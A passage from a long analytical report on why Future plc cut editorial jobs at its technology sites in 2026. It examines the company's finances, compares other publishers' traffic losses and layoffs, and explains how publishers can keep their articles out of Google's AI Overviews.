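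Future's debt had become more of a concern, though. In the six months to March 2026, net debt rose from £276.4 million to £314.1 million, largely because Future bought Sheerluxe, paid dividends and bought back shares. Over the same period, net debt rose from 1.3 to 1.6 times annual adjusted EBITDA. Future had said it wanted to lower this ratio to 1 over time, but falling profit raises the ratio even if the company borrows nothing more.

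Managers also expected profit to fall further. For the 2027 financial year, Future forecast another small decline in organic revenue and a margin of 22% to 24%. If revenue fell by 2%, adjusted EBITDA would be £153 million to £167 million, before allowing for the planned sale of the business publishing division. Future published this forecast in December, but it had said in May that it would revise its projections as part of its annual budgeting, so it probably expected a similar fall when it decided on the October cuts.

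## How Future responded: fewer jobs, asset sales and new income

Future had enough cash to keep the people it dismissed in October 2026. Its managers had to decide whether each site earned enough to justify the cost of its team, and falling visits had changed that calculation for the technology sites.

### What a job costs and what it brings in

In the six months to March 2026, Future spent £109.9 million on employees, about two-fifths of its costs, measured as revenue minus adjusted EBITDA. Morningstar's *Future PLC* lists 2,991 employees, so the average employee cost about £73,000 a year. Editors and reviewers probably cost less, because the average includes executives and sales staff on commission.

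Suppose a website has six staff at that average cost, or £440,000 a year, and earns 20p per visit, like the invented laptop review described earlier. With 250,000 visits a month, it takes in £600,000 a year and has £160,000 left after paying its staff. If it loses 40% of its visits, it takes in £360,000 and falls £80,000 short. Cutting two jobs would restore a surplus of about £67,000 if the other four staff can keep the remaining readers. If the smaller team publishes less and visits fall again, managers will soon have to decide whether to cut more jobs.

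Some of Future's other costs are harder to cut without losing revenue straight away. In the 2025 financial year, Go.Compare spent £75 million on television campaigns and search adverts, and it would quickly lose customers if it stopped. A published article can keep earning for months after its writer has left, so a publisher that dismisses editorial staff saves money before most of the damage appears.

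When Li Ying presented the annual results in December 2025, he told analysts, "We don't run brands to be unprofitable," according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Future H2 2025 Earnings Report* (2025). Future closed about ten brands in the following financial year, Business Quarter reported.

The savings from the job cuts were small compared with the fall in profit. At the average staff cost, the net loss of 30 editorial posts in January would save about £2.2 million a year, while adjusted EBITDA fell by £43.3 million in the 2026 financial year. Cuts of this size can reduce a site's costs to match its income, but they can't restore the group's profit. Redundancies also cost money at first. Future spent £2.7 million on them in the 2025 financial year, according to Press Gazette, before either of the 2026 rounds that affected the technology titles.

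### Why the technology sites lost staff

Li Ying's four brand categories help determine which titles get money, with the "portfolio brands" paying for growth elsewhere. Future said in its half-year report that the categories allowed it to "prioritise our resources to where these yield the best results". This system puts a title that gets most of its readers and revenue through Google at a disadvantage. The title needs newsletters, videos and a social media following to rely less on search, but its shrinking income makes it hard to justify the staff to produce them.

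Technology sites also publish many buying guides, and Future's commission from reviews and guides was falling faster than its other revenue. This probably explains why the technology titles lost staff in both January and October. But Future has not said which category Tom's Guide, TechRadar or Android Central belongs to, so the link between the categories and the cuts is an inference.

The cuts also reached titles that depended less on Google. Kerr (2026), in *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership*, reported on 4 December that Future was laying off staff at GamesRadar+. The company had described all its gaming titles as "in transition", meaning they had begun to find readers outside Google.

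Li Ying's preferred example of a successful change is Kiplinger, an American personal finance title. He told analysts that its digital audience had grown by 16% through social media, email and links from other sites, and that its digital revenue had grown by 10%. But this doesn't show that Android Central could do the same, because Kiplinger sells subscriptions to people who follow their investments all year, while many readers of a phone review want a single answer before they buy.

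### Whether AI replaced the editors

The evidence suggests that falling visits and income led to the job cuts, and Li Ying gave staff that reason in the memo Tobitt saw. Future has not said that AI now does the editors' work. It promotes its articles as "human-originated" and argues that such work becomes more valuable as AI spreads.

The company does use AI for other tasks. Its business division has a tool called AdGenie that suggests wording for clients' adverts, and Tom's Guide has an AI search tool for shoppers. In December 2025, Li Ying announced a programme to save £20 million a year by 2028, partly by using AI tools to automate work. Future expected to save £5 million in the 2026 financial year, in what it called back-office and front-office functions, which could include editorial desks. A year later, Kerr reported that Future would provide ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for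 companies, across the whole organisation to "support employees in their day-to-day work".

Such tools might let a smaller team produce the same number of articles, making jobs easier to cut. The January notices came about seven weeks after Li Ying announced the savings programme, so automation may have played some part in that round. But none of these statements describes AI writing reviews or news, and Kerr reported the company-wide roll-out two months after the October cuts.

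### Buybacks, dividends and acquisitions

In the 2026 financial year, Future spent far more on its shareholders and on one acquisition than it could save by cutting editorial jobs.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Share buybacks, year to September 2026 | £53.2m |
| Initial payment for Sheerluxe, January 2026 | £39.9m |
| Dividend paid in February 2026 | £16.0m |
| Annual saving from 30 fewer editorial posts, at the average staff cost | about £2.2m |

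In December 2025, Future announced a £30 million share buyback, its fifth, and made its ordinary dividend five times as large. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, so each remaining share represents a larger part of its profit. Earlier buybacks had already softened the fall in Future's earnings per share. In the year to September 2025, adjusted operating profit fell by 8% but adjusted earnings per share fell by only 1%, according to Future plc.

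Suleman, the finance chief, argued that Future could afford to invest in its titles, buy small companies and pay shareholders at the same time. He expected capital spending of about 3% of revenue, since a publisher has no factories to maintain. The board also believed that the stock market undervalued Future, which would make buying back its own shares a good investment.

The timing has looked poor so far. Future spent £36.9 million of the £53.2 million before the end of March, when its profit warning sent the share price down. The shares lost 45% of their value between the start of 2026 and 23 June, according to FTSE Russell.

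The buyback money would have covered the 30 editorial posts for about 24 years, so Future had a choice, but this doesn't prove that it chose badly. For shareholders, an editor is worth paying only if the work eventually brings in more than it costs. The case for keeping the staff is stronger if their articles support other income that doesn't appear in the site's own accounts, as articles do for several of Future's new products.

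Future bought Sheerluxe in January, in the same week that it warned its technology staff. Alliance News' *Future acquires UK digital publisher SheerLuxe for PS40 million* (2026) reported that the fashion and lifestyle publisher had earned £5.1 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation on revenue of £12.6 million in the year to September 2025. The initial price of £40 million was nearly eight times those earnings. The total could rise to £80 million only if profit kept growing at a double-digit rate until the 2029 financial year and Sheerluxe's managers stayed.

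Buying Sheerluxe added about £3 million to Future's interest costs, roughly what the company pays 40 average employees in a year. Sheerluxe's profit more than covers that interest, so the deal didn't directly take money away from the technology sites. Management wanted Sheerluxe because its readers come from social media, newsletters and podcasts. City AM's *Future bets on SheerLuxe as Google squeezes digital publishers* put Sheerluxe's profit margin at around 40%, well above Future's own. Investors liked the deal at first, and Future's shares were up 5.4% on the morning of the announcement.

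The older acquisitions are harder to defend. Ponsford calculated in April 2026 that Future had spent about £1.6 billion on buying other companies but was worth £267 million, down from a peak of nearly £4 billion in 2021. He wrote that digital growth had not made up for the decline of Future's magazines, and that the company had failed to build significant revenue from online subscriptions. Much of the money had gone into businesses that need steady traffic, including the technology sites.

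Comparing the £1.6 billion Future spent on acquisitions with its stock market value of £267 million overstates the loss, because the market value leaves out what Future owes its lenders. Adding its net debt of £314.1 million gives a value of about £580 million, still little more than a third of what it spent. The acquired businesses have also earned a lot over the years, including a good part of the £462.5 million of adjusted EBITDA that Future made in the 2024 and 2025 financial years combined. The acquisitions left Future exposed to Google, but their earnings also paid for much of what it has done since.

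In December 2025, months before the profit warning, Barclays analyst Nick Dempsey asked Li Ying whether it was risky to depend so heavily on Google Discover, which Google could change or remove at any time. Li Ying replied that Future had a diversified audience and specialists who dealt with changes to Google's systems. He did not say what the company would do if the feed disappeared.

Debt has since limited what Future can do. It had £600 million of borrowing facilities in March 2026, so it was not about to run out of credit, but the board said in May that it would focus on reducing net debt in the second half of the financial year. Future still spent another £16.3 million on its own shares in those six months before pausing the buyback.

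### The sale to Stagwell

On 3 December 2026, Future announced that it would sell its business publishing division to Stagwell, an American marketing group, for $74 million. Future had earlier confirmed in *Response to media speculation* that it was considering options for the division. Stagwell will get about 150 partnerships with professional associations and 15 titles, including ITPro, a technology site, and SmartBrief, which sends industry newsletters.

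The division had revenue of £52.5 million in the 2026 financial year, about 7% of the group's total, and adjusted EBITDA of £13.5 million. The price is 4.2 times that profit. Stagwell will pay $35 million when the sale completes, which Future expects in January 2027, then $20.5 million six months later and $18.5 million six months after that. Future says the later payments carry no further conditions.

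Future plans to use the proceeds to repay debt. It expects debt to rise relative to profit in the first half of the 2027 financial year, then fall as the later payments arrive. When the sale completes, Future will lose all of the division's profit but will have received less than half of the price, and profit in the rest of the company is likely to keep falling. It will also keep about £1.9 million of the division's costs, which it aims to eliminate by September 2028.

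Stagwell's price of 4.2 times profit is lower than the nearly eight times that Future paid for Sheerluxe, but Sheerluxe was growing quickly, while the business division's revenue was roughly flat. In May 2026, Future's market value plus net debt was about 3.2 times the adjusted EBITDA that analysts expected for the year. On that measure, Stagwell agreed to pay a higher multiple for the division than investors were paying for Future as a whole, which gives some support to the board's view that the shares were too cheap.

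Conway (2026), in *Future sells B2B unit to focus on B2C and Go.Compare*, noted that Future's shares rose 10% the day before the announcement, possibly because investors had heard about the deal, and barely moved on the day. Stagwell is also exploring a wider commercial relationship with Future's consumer titles, which Conway took as a sign that Stagwell sees potential in them.

The sale of the business division will reduce Future's debt but leave it more dependent on consumer titles, including those that are losing visits. A year earlier, Suleman had described the division as "fairly immune" to changes in AI search.

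### Earning money without visits from Google

Future calls its plan for coping with less search traffic "Google Zero". When an analyst asked whether readers from Google Discover counted, Li Ying said he meant email, direct visits and social media. The plan includes several new products, and nearly all the evidence that they work comes from Future.

Direct advertising, which Future's own staff sell, is the only alternative that is already large. It brought in roughly £46 million in the six months to March 2026, by the estimate given earlier, so its 8% growth added about £3.4 million. Programmatic advertising and affiliate revenue fell by nearly £16 million in total over the same period.

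Future also reported that its advertising yields rose by 13%, but much of this increase may be due to fewer visits rather than higher advertising prices. Digital advertising revenue fell by 3% while sessions fell by 15%, which raises revenue per session by about 14%. If Future measures yield this way, the increase mainly reflects advertising revenue holding up better than visits, partly because some campaigns don't run on its websites.

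Collab, Future's creator scheme, invites people with their own followers to publish on its sites. Who What Wear, for example, has published work by the stylist Karla Welch. Future sells adverts around the creators' posts, earns commission when readers buy what they recommend, and shares the revenue with them. This carries little risk because Future pays only when a post earns something. The scheme is also very small. In the six months to March 2026, it produced just over two million page views, while Future's sites received about 1.7 billion visits. Future said the scheme had brought in extra revenue but didn't say how much.

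Future+, a membership scheme that offers readers extra tools and features, earns money indirectly. Longer visits leave room for more adverts, and Future learns more about its readers. Future+ had 67,000 members on three titles by December 2025 and 200,000 on seven by May 2026. Li Ying said that members' visits were at least four times as long as unknown users' visits, but the keenest readers are the most likely to join, so the scheme may have changed their behaviour very little. Future has published no revenue figure for the scheme.

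Information from members also goes into Helix, a service launched in March 2026 that helps advertisers target people likely to buy. Future reported that people clicked on adverts 21% more often when it used Helix, but did not say whether the adverts and readers were otherwise comparable.

Future sells Future Optic to advertisers that want chatbots and AI Overviews to mention their products. Those systems often cite Future's sites. Future's staff study which articles the systems cite and use what they learn to produce sponsored articles and other material for clients. In late summer 2025, Future produced a package for Samsung that it described as educating "humans and bots". Li Ying said that mentions of the product rose by 23% to 33%, with almost 5,000 citations in AI answers. He didn't describe a comparison with similar products that had no campaign, so some of the rise could have come from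 Samsung's other marketing.

Optic is the only new publishing product with a revenue figure. In May 2026, Future said it had sold £2 million "to date" and had £10 million "booked for the full year". The £2 million may cover work it had already delivered, but Future didn't explain the difference. £10 million would be 1.4% of annual revenue, and less than the £12.2 million of affiliate revenue that Future lost in six months. Future describes Optic as an advertising package, so its revenue probably also counts towards the growth in direct advertising.

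The job cuts could weaken Optic, because its selling point is that AI systems treat titles such as TechRadar and Tom's Guide as reliable sources. AI systems cite those titles partly because their staff test products and keep reviews up to date, but those titles lost the most editorial jobs in January. Readers may also mistake an advertiser's message for independent advice, because a sponsored article normally carries a label on the publisher's site, but an AI answer based on it may leave the label out.

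Future is trying to rescue its affiliate revenue with Signal, a new shopping product. Editors and creators put together collections of products that readers can find on a website, on social media, by email or through Go.Compare, and Future earns commission when someone buys. Signal also includes Product Finder, the AI shopping tool on Tom's Guide. By December 2025, Future had published more than 160 collections, with over 900,000 page views. In May 2026, Future was about to submit a ChatGPT app for Who What Wear that would recommend products inside the chatbot. Future has given no sales figure for Signal, but affiliate revenue fell by 24% in the first six months after its launch, so any gain from Signal was much smaller than the losses elsewhere.

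Licensing earns money without needing readers, because AI companies pay to use a publisher's articles in their products. Future made its first agreement with OpenAI in 2024 and renewed it in December 2026, Kerr reported. Future's half-year results don't list AI licensing separately. If Future counts it under "other media", which brought in £14.1 million in the six months to March 2026, licensing earned at most that much in the period, and probably much less. The renewal also makes Future a bigger customer of OpenAI, because it will use ChatGPT Enterprise throughout the company. The cost of that service could offset some of what OpenAI pays for the articles.

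## The same pressure at other publishers

If lost search visits led to the cuts at Future, other publishers that depend on search should have cut jobs too, and publishers that earn their money in other ways should have cut fewer. Comparing the two groups can show whether the explanation holds at other publishers, though it can't prove what happened at Future.

Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, and visits from Google Discover fell by 21%. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* gives these figures, which come from Chartbeat, a company that measures readership for publishers.

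Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) used Chartbeat data to show that visits from search engines fell over two years by 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at large ones. The small publishers' sites had 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, far fewer than Future's main titles. Axios suggested that well-known publishers are better protected because more readers come to them directly, but Reach's size did not protect it.

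### Reach

Reach, the UK's largest commercial news publisher, owns the Mirror, the Express and dozens of local titles. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs* that the company proposed in September 2026 to cut about 220 editorial jobs and create 60 new ones, a net loss of about 160. It also planned to close the Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo websites. David Higgerson, the chief content officer, told staff that Reach was the dominant publisher in almost every local market it served, but not in the areas those three sites covered.

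Two months earlier, Reach had reported that visits from Google fell by 55% in the first half of 2026 and page views on its own sites fell by 40%. If nothing else changed, Google supplied about 73% of those page views a year earlier (40 ÷ 55). The share was lower if traffic from other sources also fell.

Reach's managers have described the link between visits and jobs more precisely than Future's have. The company used to give reporters page view targets and urge them to file several stories a day. Piers North, the chief executive, said this volume "obviously was there to attract the referrals in" (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach moves away from ‘volume’ as traffic, revenue and share price plunge*). An extra article takes as long to write as before but now brings in fewer readers, so Reach decided to publish less. Most of its new jobs are meant to support subscriptions and longer videos.

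But Reach would have been under pressure to save money even if Google had changed nothing, because it still earns most of its income from newspapers. According to the company's statement in InPublishing, *Reach announces half year results* (2026), revenue fell by £23.1 million to £232.9 million in the first half of 2026. Print accounted for £16.1 million of the fall and digital for £6.9 million. The number of newspapers sold fell by 22%. Reach is also paying £57 million a year to fill a gap in its pension schemes, more than half of its 2025 adjusted operating profit of £104.7 million.

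Reach's adjusted operating profit fell by only £1.8 million, to £43.0 million, because the company cut its costs by 10.3%. Some of the saving came from the previous round of job cuts, announced in September 2025. Reach planned 321 redundancies and 135 new roles, but Press Gazette's *Plunging Google Discover traffic hits Reach digital revenue* (2026) reported that the final reduction was smaller. Reach kept its profit nearly level by cutting early and repeatedly, whereas Future's adjusted EBITDA fell by about a quarter over six months before its October cuts.

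The 55% figure covers visits from Google, which normally include Discover as well as search. Press Gazette blamed a plunge in Discover traffic for Reach's weak digital revenue in late 2025. AI Overviews can't have caused the part of the loss that came from Discover.

Reach presented a 49% rise in revenue per thousand page views as good news. As with Future's advertising yields, nearly all of the rise comes from page views (down 40%) falling faster than digital revenue (down 11%).

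### Business Insider

Business Insider, an American business news site owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, announced on 2 December 2026 that it would cut about 25% of its staff. Chief executive Christian Baesler wrote that search and social media were sending "less reliable traffic" and that "AI answers more and more questions directly", according to memos published in *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026).

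Before announcing plans to cut a quarter of its staff, Business Insider had already cut 8% of its workforce in 2024 and 21% in 2025, then 5% of its newsroom in May 2026 and 20 product and technology jobs that September (Tilo, 2026, *Business Insider to cut a quarter of staff*). If it had hired nobody in between, the cuts of 8%, 21% and 25% alone would have left it with about 55% of the staff it had at the start of 2024.

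When Business Insider made its 2025 cuts, Barbara Peng, then chief executive, told staff that "70% of our business has some degree of traffic sensitivity", according to MediaPost's *'Business Insider' Lays Off 21% Of Staff*. She wanted a company small enough to survive "extreme traffic drops outside of our control". Business Insider also gave up most of its commerce business, which earned money from shopping articles, because it relied on search. Future's affiliate revenue has also fallen, and in July 2026 Reach proposed cutting eight jobs from its affiliate team. The three publishers have different readers, but all have lost ground in shopping articles or withdrawn from them.

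AI Overviews can't explain all of Business Insider's decline. UCLA Anderson Review reported that the site's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but Google launched AI Overviews in the United States only in the last year of that period. The company cut 8% of its staff in January 2024, months before the launch. Reuters' *Business Insider cuts 21% of workforce, memo shows* (2025) linked the next round of cuts to both shrinking search traffic and the growing use of tools such as ChatGPT.

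The December cuts also have other possible causes. Baesler had taken over in June, and new chief executives often reorganise a company whatever its traffic. *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year* (Katz, 2026) reported that the newsroom lost a smaller share of its jobs than other departments did. If the company had made the cuts only because it was producing too many articles for too few readers, the newsroom would probably have lost at least as large a share as other departments. Baesler also told staff that the product and engineering teams would move to an "AI-native way of working", so those teams may need fewer people for reasons unrelated to search.

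Business Insider's plan for its remaining staff resembles Future's. The company has launched seven series of newsletters, videos and events built around individual journalists, and will add a more expensive subscription in early 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*, reported that the journalists leading these series will later receive a share of what the series earn. Future makes a similar offer to the creators in its Collab scheme.

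### Ziff Davis, the closest match

Ziff Davis is a better comparison for Future than Reach or Business Insider, because those two publish mostly news, while Future's technology sites publish product reviews and buying guides. The American company already owned PCMag, which tests computers and software, when it bought the technology site CNET in 2024. Both sites compete with Future's TechRadar and Tom's Guide for the same searches and earn advertising income and affiliate commission in much the same way.

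A ranking change could therefore help Ziff Davis while it hurts Future, but AI Overviews should hurt both. Halevi's estimates show steep falls at technology sites that Future doesn't own, but they can't separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of lower rankings.

Job losses at Ziff Davis are harder to interpret. The manager of technology coverage at IGN, which the group has owned since 2013, lost his job in September 2026, but the cause is hard to infer from one dismissal. The group's financial results are no more informative, because Ziff Davis also built up large businesses in health information and online security. A good year for the group could hide a bad one at CNET, just as Go.Compare's results can hide what is happening at TechRadar.

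### The Telegraph's cuts

The Telegraph, a British newspaper that sells subscriptions, announced cuts of up to 100 jobs in October 2026 and linked them to becoming an "AI-powered" business. The cuts at both the Telegraph and Future would probably be counted as job losses "caused by AI", although AI plays a different part in each.

The Telegraph's stated plan is closer to replacing staff with software than to cutting jobs because AI Overviews have reduced its readership. It would therefore be a mistake to count the plan as evidence that AI Overviews destroy jobs, even if the newspaper has also lost some visits from search. If Google withdrew AI Overviews, a publisher that had dismissed an editor because it lost readers to them might recover those readers and hire again, but a publisher that had bought software to do much of the editor's work would have no reason to.

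Until recently, few publishers said that AI was doing their journalists' work. In the Oxford report's survey of 280 media leaders in 51 countries, 67% said that AI efficiencies had not yet saved any jobs. The survey took place around the end of 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. Managers may also be reluctant to admit to replacing people. Still, the responses make it less likely that automation caused most of the cuts that publishers had blamed on traffic by the time of the survey.

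### Publishers that did well

The Independent has reported record revenue, the Financial Times is still doing well, and Computer Weekly has expanded its editorial team.

The Financial Times sells subscriptions, mainly to people who need business news for their work and to companies that buy access for their staff. These readers open the site or the app because they have already paid for it. AI Overviews may keep some potential subscribers from discovering the newspaper through search, but they don't immediately reduce the income from existing ones. The newspaper's success is consistent with the explanation that publishers suffer more when they depend more on search.

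Computer Weekly is free to read and written for people who buy technology for large organisations. Its owner, TechTarget, sells technology suppliers access to those buyers and information about what they are researching. One reader about to choose a supplier for a hospital can be worth more to an advertiser than thousands looking up how to turn off notifications. The title can therefore lose many casual visitors without losing much income. Future's business division had similar customers, and its revenue was roughly flat in the 2026 financial year.

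The Independent fits this explanation less well. It stopped printing in 2016, most of its articles are free, and it relies heavily on advertising, so it should be more exposed than Reach. Its revenue may have grown because it took over the running of BuzzFeed and HuffPost in the UK in 2024. Revenue can also rise while visits fall, as happened with Future's direct advertising.

Dates matter in all three cases because publishers report annual results months after the year ends. A record for 2025 is therefore weak evidence about 2026, when Reach lost more than half of its visits from Google. A publisher might also have hired its extra journalists before its own traffic fell.

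Subscriptions don't always protect publishers from job cuts either. The Washington Post eliminated about a third of its staff in February 2026, and executive editor Matt Murray cited a steep decline in online traffic (Pew Research Center, 2026). But the Post had been losing money for several years, and more than 200,000 subscribers cancelled in late 2024 after its owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped it from endorsing a presidential candidate. The sports, local and foreign desks were among the hardest hit, and foreign reporting has little in common with the how-to guides that AI Overviews replace most easily.

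### The Association of Online Publishers study

All of these companies attracted attention because something had gone unusually badly or well. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP) study mentioned earlier gives a broader view of traffic, though not of jobs. The AOP hired a consultancy, DJB Strategies, to analyse six months of visits to 147 websites from eight large publishing groups. The analysts left out the many pages with few readers, so the data covered 10.8 billion page views, about 80% of the groups' total traffic.

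Reeves, writing for the AOP, reported that visits from Google's ordinary search results fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The prediction that they will halve by the third quarter of 2027 assumes that they keep falling by the same percentage for ten quarters:

share of visits remaining = (1 − 0.071)^10 = 0.48

The arithmetic is right, but the prediction rests on the change between just two quarters. A quarterly fall of 4% would leave publishers with about two-thirds of their visits by the same date, and a fall of 10% with about a third. The comparison also doesn't account for differences between what people search for in winter and in spring, which may be why visits to sports articles rose by 37% and visits to travel articles by 22%.

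Future and Reach have since reported results that show how unreliable such a projection can be for a single company. Consumer and business publishers in the study lost 18% of their Google visits in one quarter, which would amount to 55% over a year, but Future's audience from Google Search was down only about 20% in the six months to March 2026. News publishers lost about 5%, which would amount to 19% over a year, but Reach lost 55%.

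The study's breakdown by article type is more useful than its forecast because it shows whether the losses occurred in the kinds of articles that AI Overviews should hurt most.

| Articles | Change in visits from Google, first to second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technology | −28% |
| Finance and business | −23% |
| Politics | −7% |
| News | +2% |
| Guides and how-to articles | more than −20% |
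| News reports of all kinds | −4% |
| Product reviews | −1% |
| Interviews | +1% |
| Opinion | +4% |

Technology did worse than any other subject, and guides did much worse than opinion or interviews. How-to articles about finance and business lost 52% of their visits, and those about food and drink lost 54%. The losses were largest where an AI Overview is most likely to replace a visit. Seasonal changes can't easily account for this, because demand for instructions would have to fall sharply in spring.

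Product reviews fell by only 1%, which seems to contradict Future's experience. The two are consistent if the analysts counted articles such as "best budget laptops" as guides and only tests of a single product as reviews, because Future complained specifically about its buying guides. Otherwise, the study suggests that reviews are safer than Future's falling commission implies, and that weak demand for gadgets caused more of the decline.

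American figures show a similar difference between news and other subjects. Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, surveyed its members over eight weeks in 2025. *Facts* (Kint, 2025) reported that their median traffic from Google search was 10% lower than a year before, down 7% for news brands and 14% for the others. Comparing the same weeks in two years removes most of the seasonal effect that complicates the AOP's figures.

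Both organisations represent publishers, many of which want Google to pay them or to change how it uses their articles, so both have a reason to publicise large losses and blame AI. The AOP's announcement called the study "concrete data to prove" that AI was reducing search traffic, but the study measured visits from Google, and a ranking update in March 2025 could also have affected some of those. Still, the uneven losses fit AI Overviews better than a general loss of interest in the publishers' websites.

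### Whether more exposed publishers cut more jobs

Future, Reach and Business Insider have all published enough information to roughly compare how much of their income depends on visits and how many jobs they cut. The staff percentages for Future and Reach show the editorial jobs cut as a share of each company's total workforce, not just its editorial staff.

| Publisher | Income that depends on visits | Change in traffic | Main source of income | Jobs cut |
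|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 16% of revenue | Sessions −15%, six months to March 2026 | Magazines, Go.Compare and digital advertising | Net 30 in January 2026, about 1% of staff, and more in October |
| Reach | At most 23% of revenue | Page views −40%, first half of 2026 | Newspapers | Net 160 in September 2026, about 5% of staff |
| Business Insider | 70% of the business | Search visits −55%, April 2022 to April 2025 | Advertising and subscriptions | About 25% of staff in December 2026 |

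Cuts were by far the deepest at the company whose income was most exposed to falling traffic, and smallest at the least exposed company. Reach and Business Insider reported the same percentage loss of visits over different periods, but Reach could still pay many of its journalists from newspaper sales.

The companies define exposure differently, so the pattern is weaker than it looks. Future's 16% covers only programmatic advertising and affiliate commission, while Peng's 70% for Business Insider covered everything with "some degree" of sensitivity to traffic. At least 60% of Future's revenue comes from brands for which Google is a major source of visits. By that measure, Future is almost as exposed as Business Insider, but it cut a much smaller share of its staff.

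These three companies are also a skewed sample, because they are easy to find only when they cut jobs and their managers mention traffic. A publisher that lost 40% of its search visits but kept all its staff would probably not have made the news, nor would one that kept its visits, cut a tenth of its staff and gave no reason. A fair test would check whether, in a large group of publishers such as the 2,500 sites in the Chartbeat data, those that lost more visits later cut more jobs.

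Even so, the comparison makes it hard to dismiss Li Ying's explanation as an excuse for Future's own problems. Publishers with different owners, readers and products have also lost visits from Google, and managers at Reach and Business Insider have changed what their journalists do as a result. It is much less clear how much of the loss AI Overviews caused, because Business Insider was losing search visits two years before they launched and Reach also lost readers from Discover.

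## Whether publishers can keep their articles out of AI Overviews

A publisher can now take its articles out of AI Overviews and keep its ordinary links in Google's results. Before June 2026, every control that removed articles from AI Overviews also damaged their ordinary listings. The new control withdraws only the publisher's own pages, so Google can still write the summary from other sites, and opting out rarely brings back the lost visits.

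### The older controls

Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for search engines, which parts of a site they may visit. They can also use tags in a page's code to tell Google what it may do with the page after fetching it.

If a publisher uses robots.txt to block Googlebot, Google's search crawler, Google can't read new articles, so it can't summarise them or rank them properly. It may still show a bare link to a page it knows about from other sites because, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* explains, robots.txt controls crawling and doesn't remove pages from the results. The noindex tag removes a page from Google Search completely. With either method, the publisher loses nearly all of its search visits, which is more than it would lose to AI Overviews.

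The nosnippet tag is less drastic. It keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews but also removes the description under the page's ordinary search link. The page can still rank, but readers have less reason to choose it over a result that has a description.

The max-snippet tag limits how many characters Google may show from a page. It does little to protect a how-to article, because the answer is often shorter than the description in a normal search result. "Open Settings, tap Notifications, then switch off the app" takes fewer than 60 characters, so a limit low enough to withhold it would also leave the article's ordinary search link with almost no text.

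Google also offers data-nosnippet, an HTML attribute that keeps a marked passage out of search descriptions and AI Overviews. A reviewer could use it to withhold a battery test result while leaving the introduction available for the search description. This does little harm to the search listing, but someone has to mark the right passage in every article.

Google-Extended is an instruction in robots.txt that stops Google from using a site's articles to train future Gemini models. It also keeps them out of answers in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for software developers. It doesn't affect the site's search listing or keep its articles out of AI Overviews.

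| Control | Can Google use the page in AI Overviews? | Effect on the ordinary listing |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | No, if Google has never read the page | At most a bare link |
| noindex | No | Removed |
| nosnippet | No | No description |
| max-snippet | Only up to the limit | Shorter description |
| data-nosnippet | Yes, except the marked passage | Description can't use that passage |
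| Google-Extended | Yes | None |
| Search generative AI control (2026) | No | None, according to Google |

Google defended the older tools in a letter to a British parliamentary committee. O'Donovan, its director of government affairs and public policy, wrote that publishers could already limit the text Google took from their pages, and that these limits applied to AI Overviews. That was true, but the limits also applied to ordinary search results, and publishers wanted to restrict only AI Overviews.

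### The new switch

In January 2026, Google said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of only its AI search features. It began testing a switch for this in June. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported that all websites worldwide had access to the switch by 31 August, four weeks before Future began warning its staff.

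Publishers can opt out of Google's AI answers in Google Search Console. According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, a site that opts out disappears from the answers and the links in them, usually within a few days. Google says it doesn't use the choice to rank the site elsewhere in search. Owners can opt out a whole site or one folder, so TechRadar could withdraw its how-to articles and leave its reviews in if it keeps the two in separate folders.

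The switch doesn't stop Google from training its models on the articles. A publisher that wants to prevent this has to use Google-Extended as well, and Google told the British competition regulator that it can't remove articles already added to a model.

A publisher also can't leave AI Overviews without leaving AI Mode and the AI summaries in Google Discover. A publisher that opts out may lose some places in Top Stories, the row of news articles that Google shows for current events. NewzDash, a company that tracks news sites' visibility, found Top Stories inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of the American trending news results it tracked that contained Top Stories, and in 17.5% of the British ones. NewzDash's founder expects a site that opts out to lose those places, but Google has not confirmed this, according to Search Engine Journal.

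### Ten guides and one test result

Suppose ten sites have published instructions for turning off an app's notifications on a particular phone, and people search for them 10,000 times a month. Without an AI Overview, 60% of searches end in a click and the sites share the clicks equally, so each gets 600 visits a month.

Google then shows an overview, which reduces total clicks by 40%, as in the experiment described earlier. That leaves 3,600 clicks, or 360 per site. If 8% of those come through links in the overview, also as in the experiment, each site gets about 29 visits from those links and 331 from its ordinary listing.

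A site that opts out loses the 29 visits and keeps the 331. It doesn't regain the 240 visits it lost to the overview, because Google can still write the same instructions from the other nine.

| Who opts out | Visits to each site that stays in | Visits to each site that opts out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 360 | – |
| One site | 363 | 331 |
| Nine sites | 619 | 331 |
| All ten, and the overview disappears | – | 600 |

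The sites would all be better off if they all left, but each gets more visits by staying in, whatever the others do. Even the last remaining site would get 619 visits by staying and only 600 by leaving, because it would have the overview's links to itself. That difference is small and assumes that people click the overview's links just as often when they all lead to one site. In practice, the phone maker's support page makes leaving together even less promising, since Google could write the overview from that page after all ten sites had left.

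Future owns several sites that might publish such a guide, including Android Central, Tom's Guide and TechRadar. If it withdrew all three, seven of the ten would remain.

Opting out could help a site recover visits when it has an exclusive test result. Suppose only one site has measured the battery life of an unusual laptop, and 1,000 people a month search for it. The site gets 600 visits a month without an overview and 360 with one that gives the result. If the site opts out and Google has no other source for the result, it could recover up to 240 visits a month.

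It might recover fewer, because Google could give the manufacturer's battery claim instead, or use a forum post or rival article that repeats the result. Google warns on the help page that content from other sites "may appear similar to yours". Opting out also works only while the result is exclusive, but many publications test a popular laptop, and most buyers will accept any of their results.

### What Britain has required

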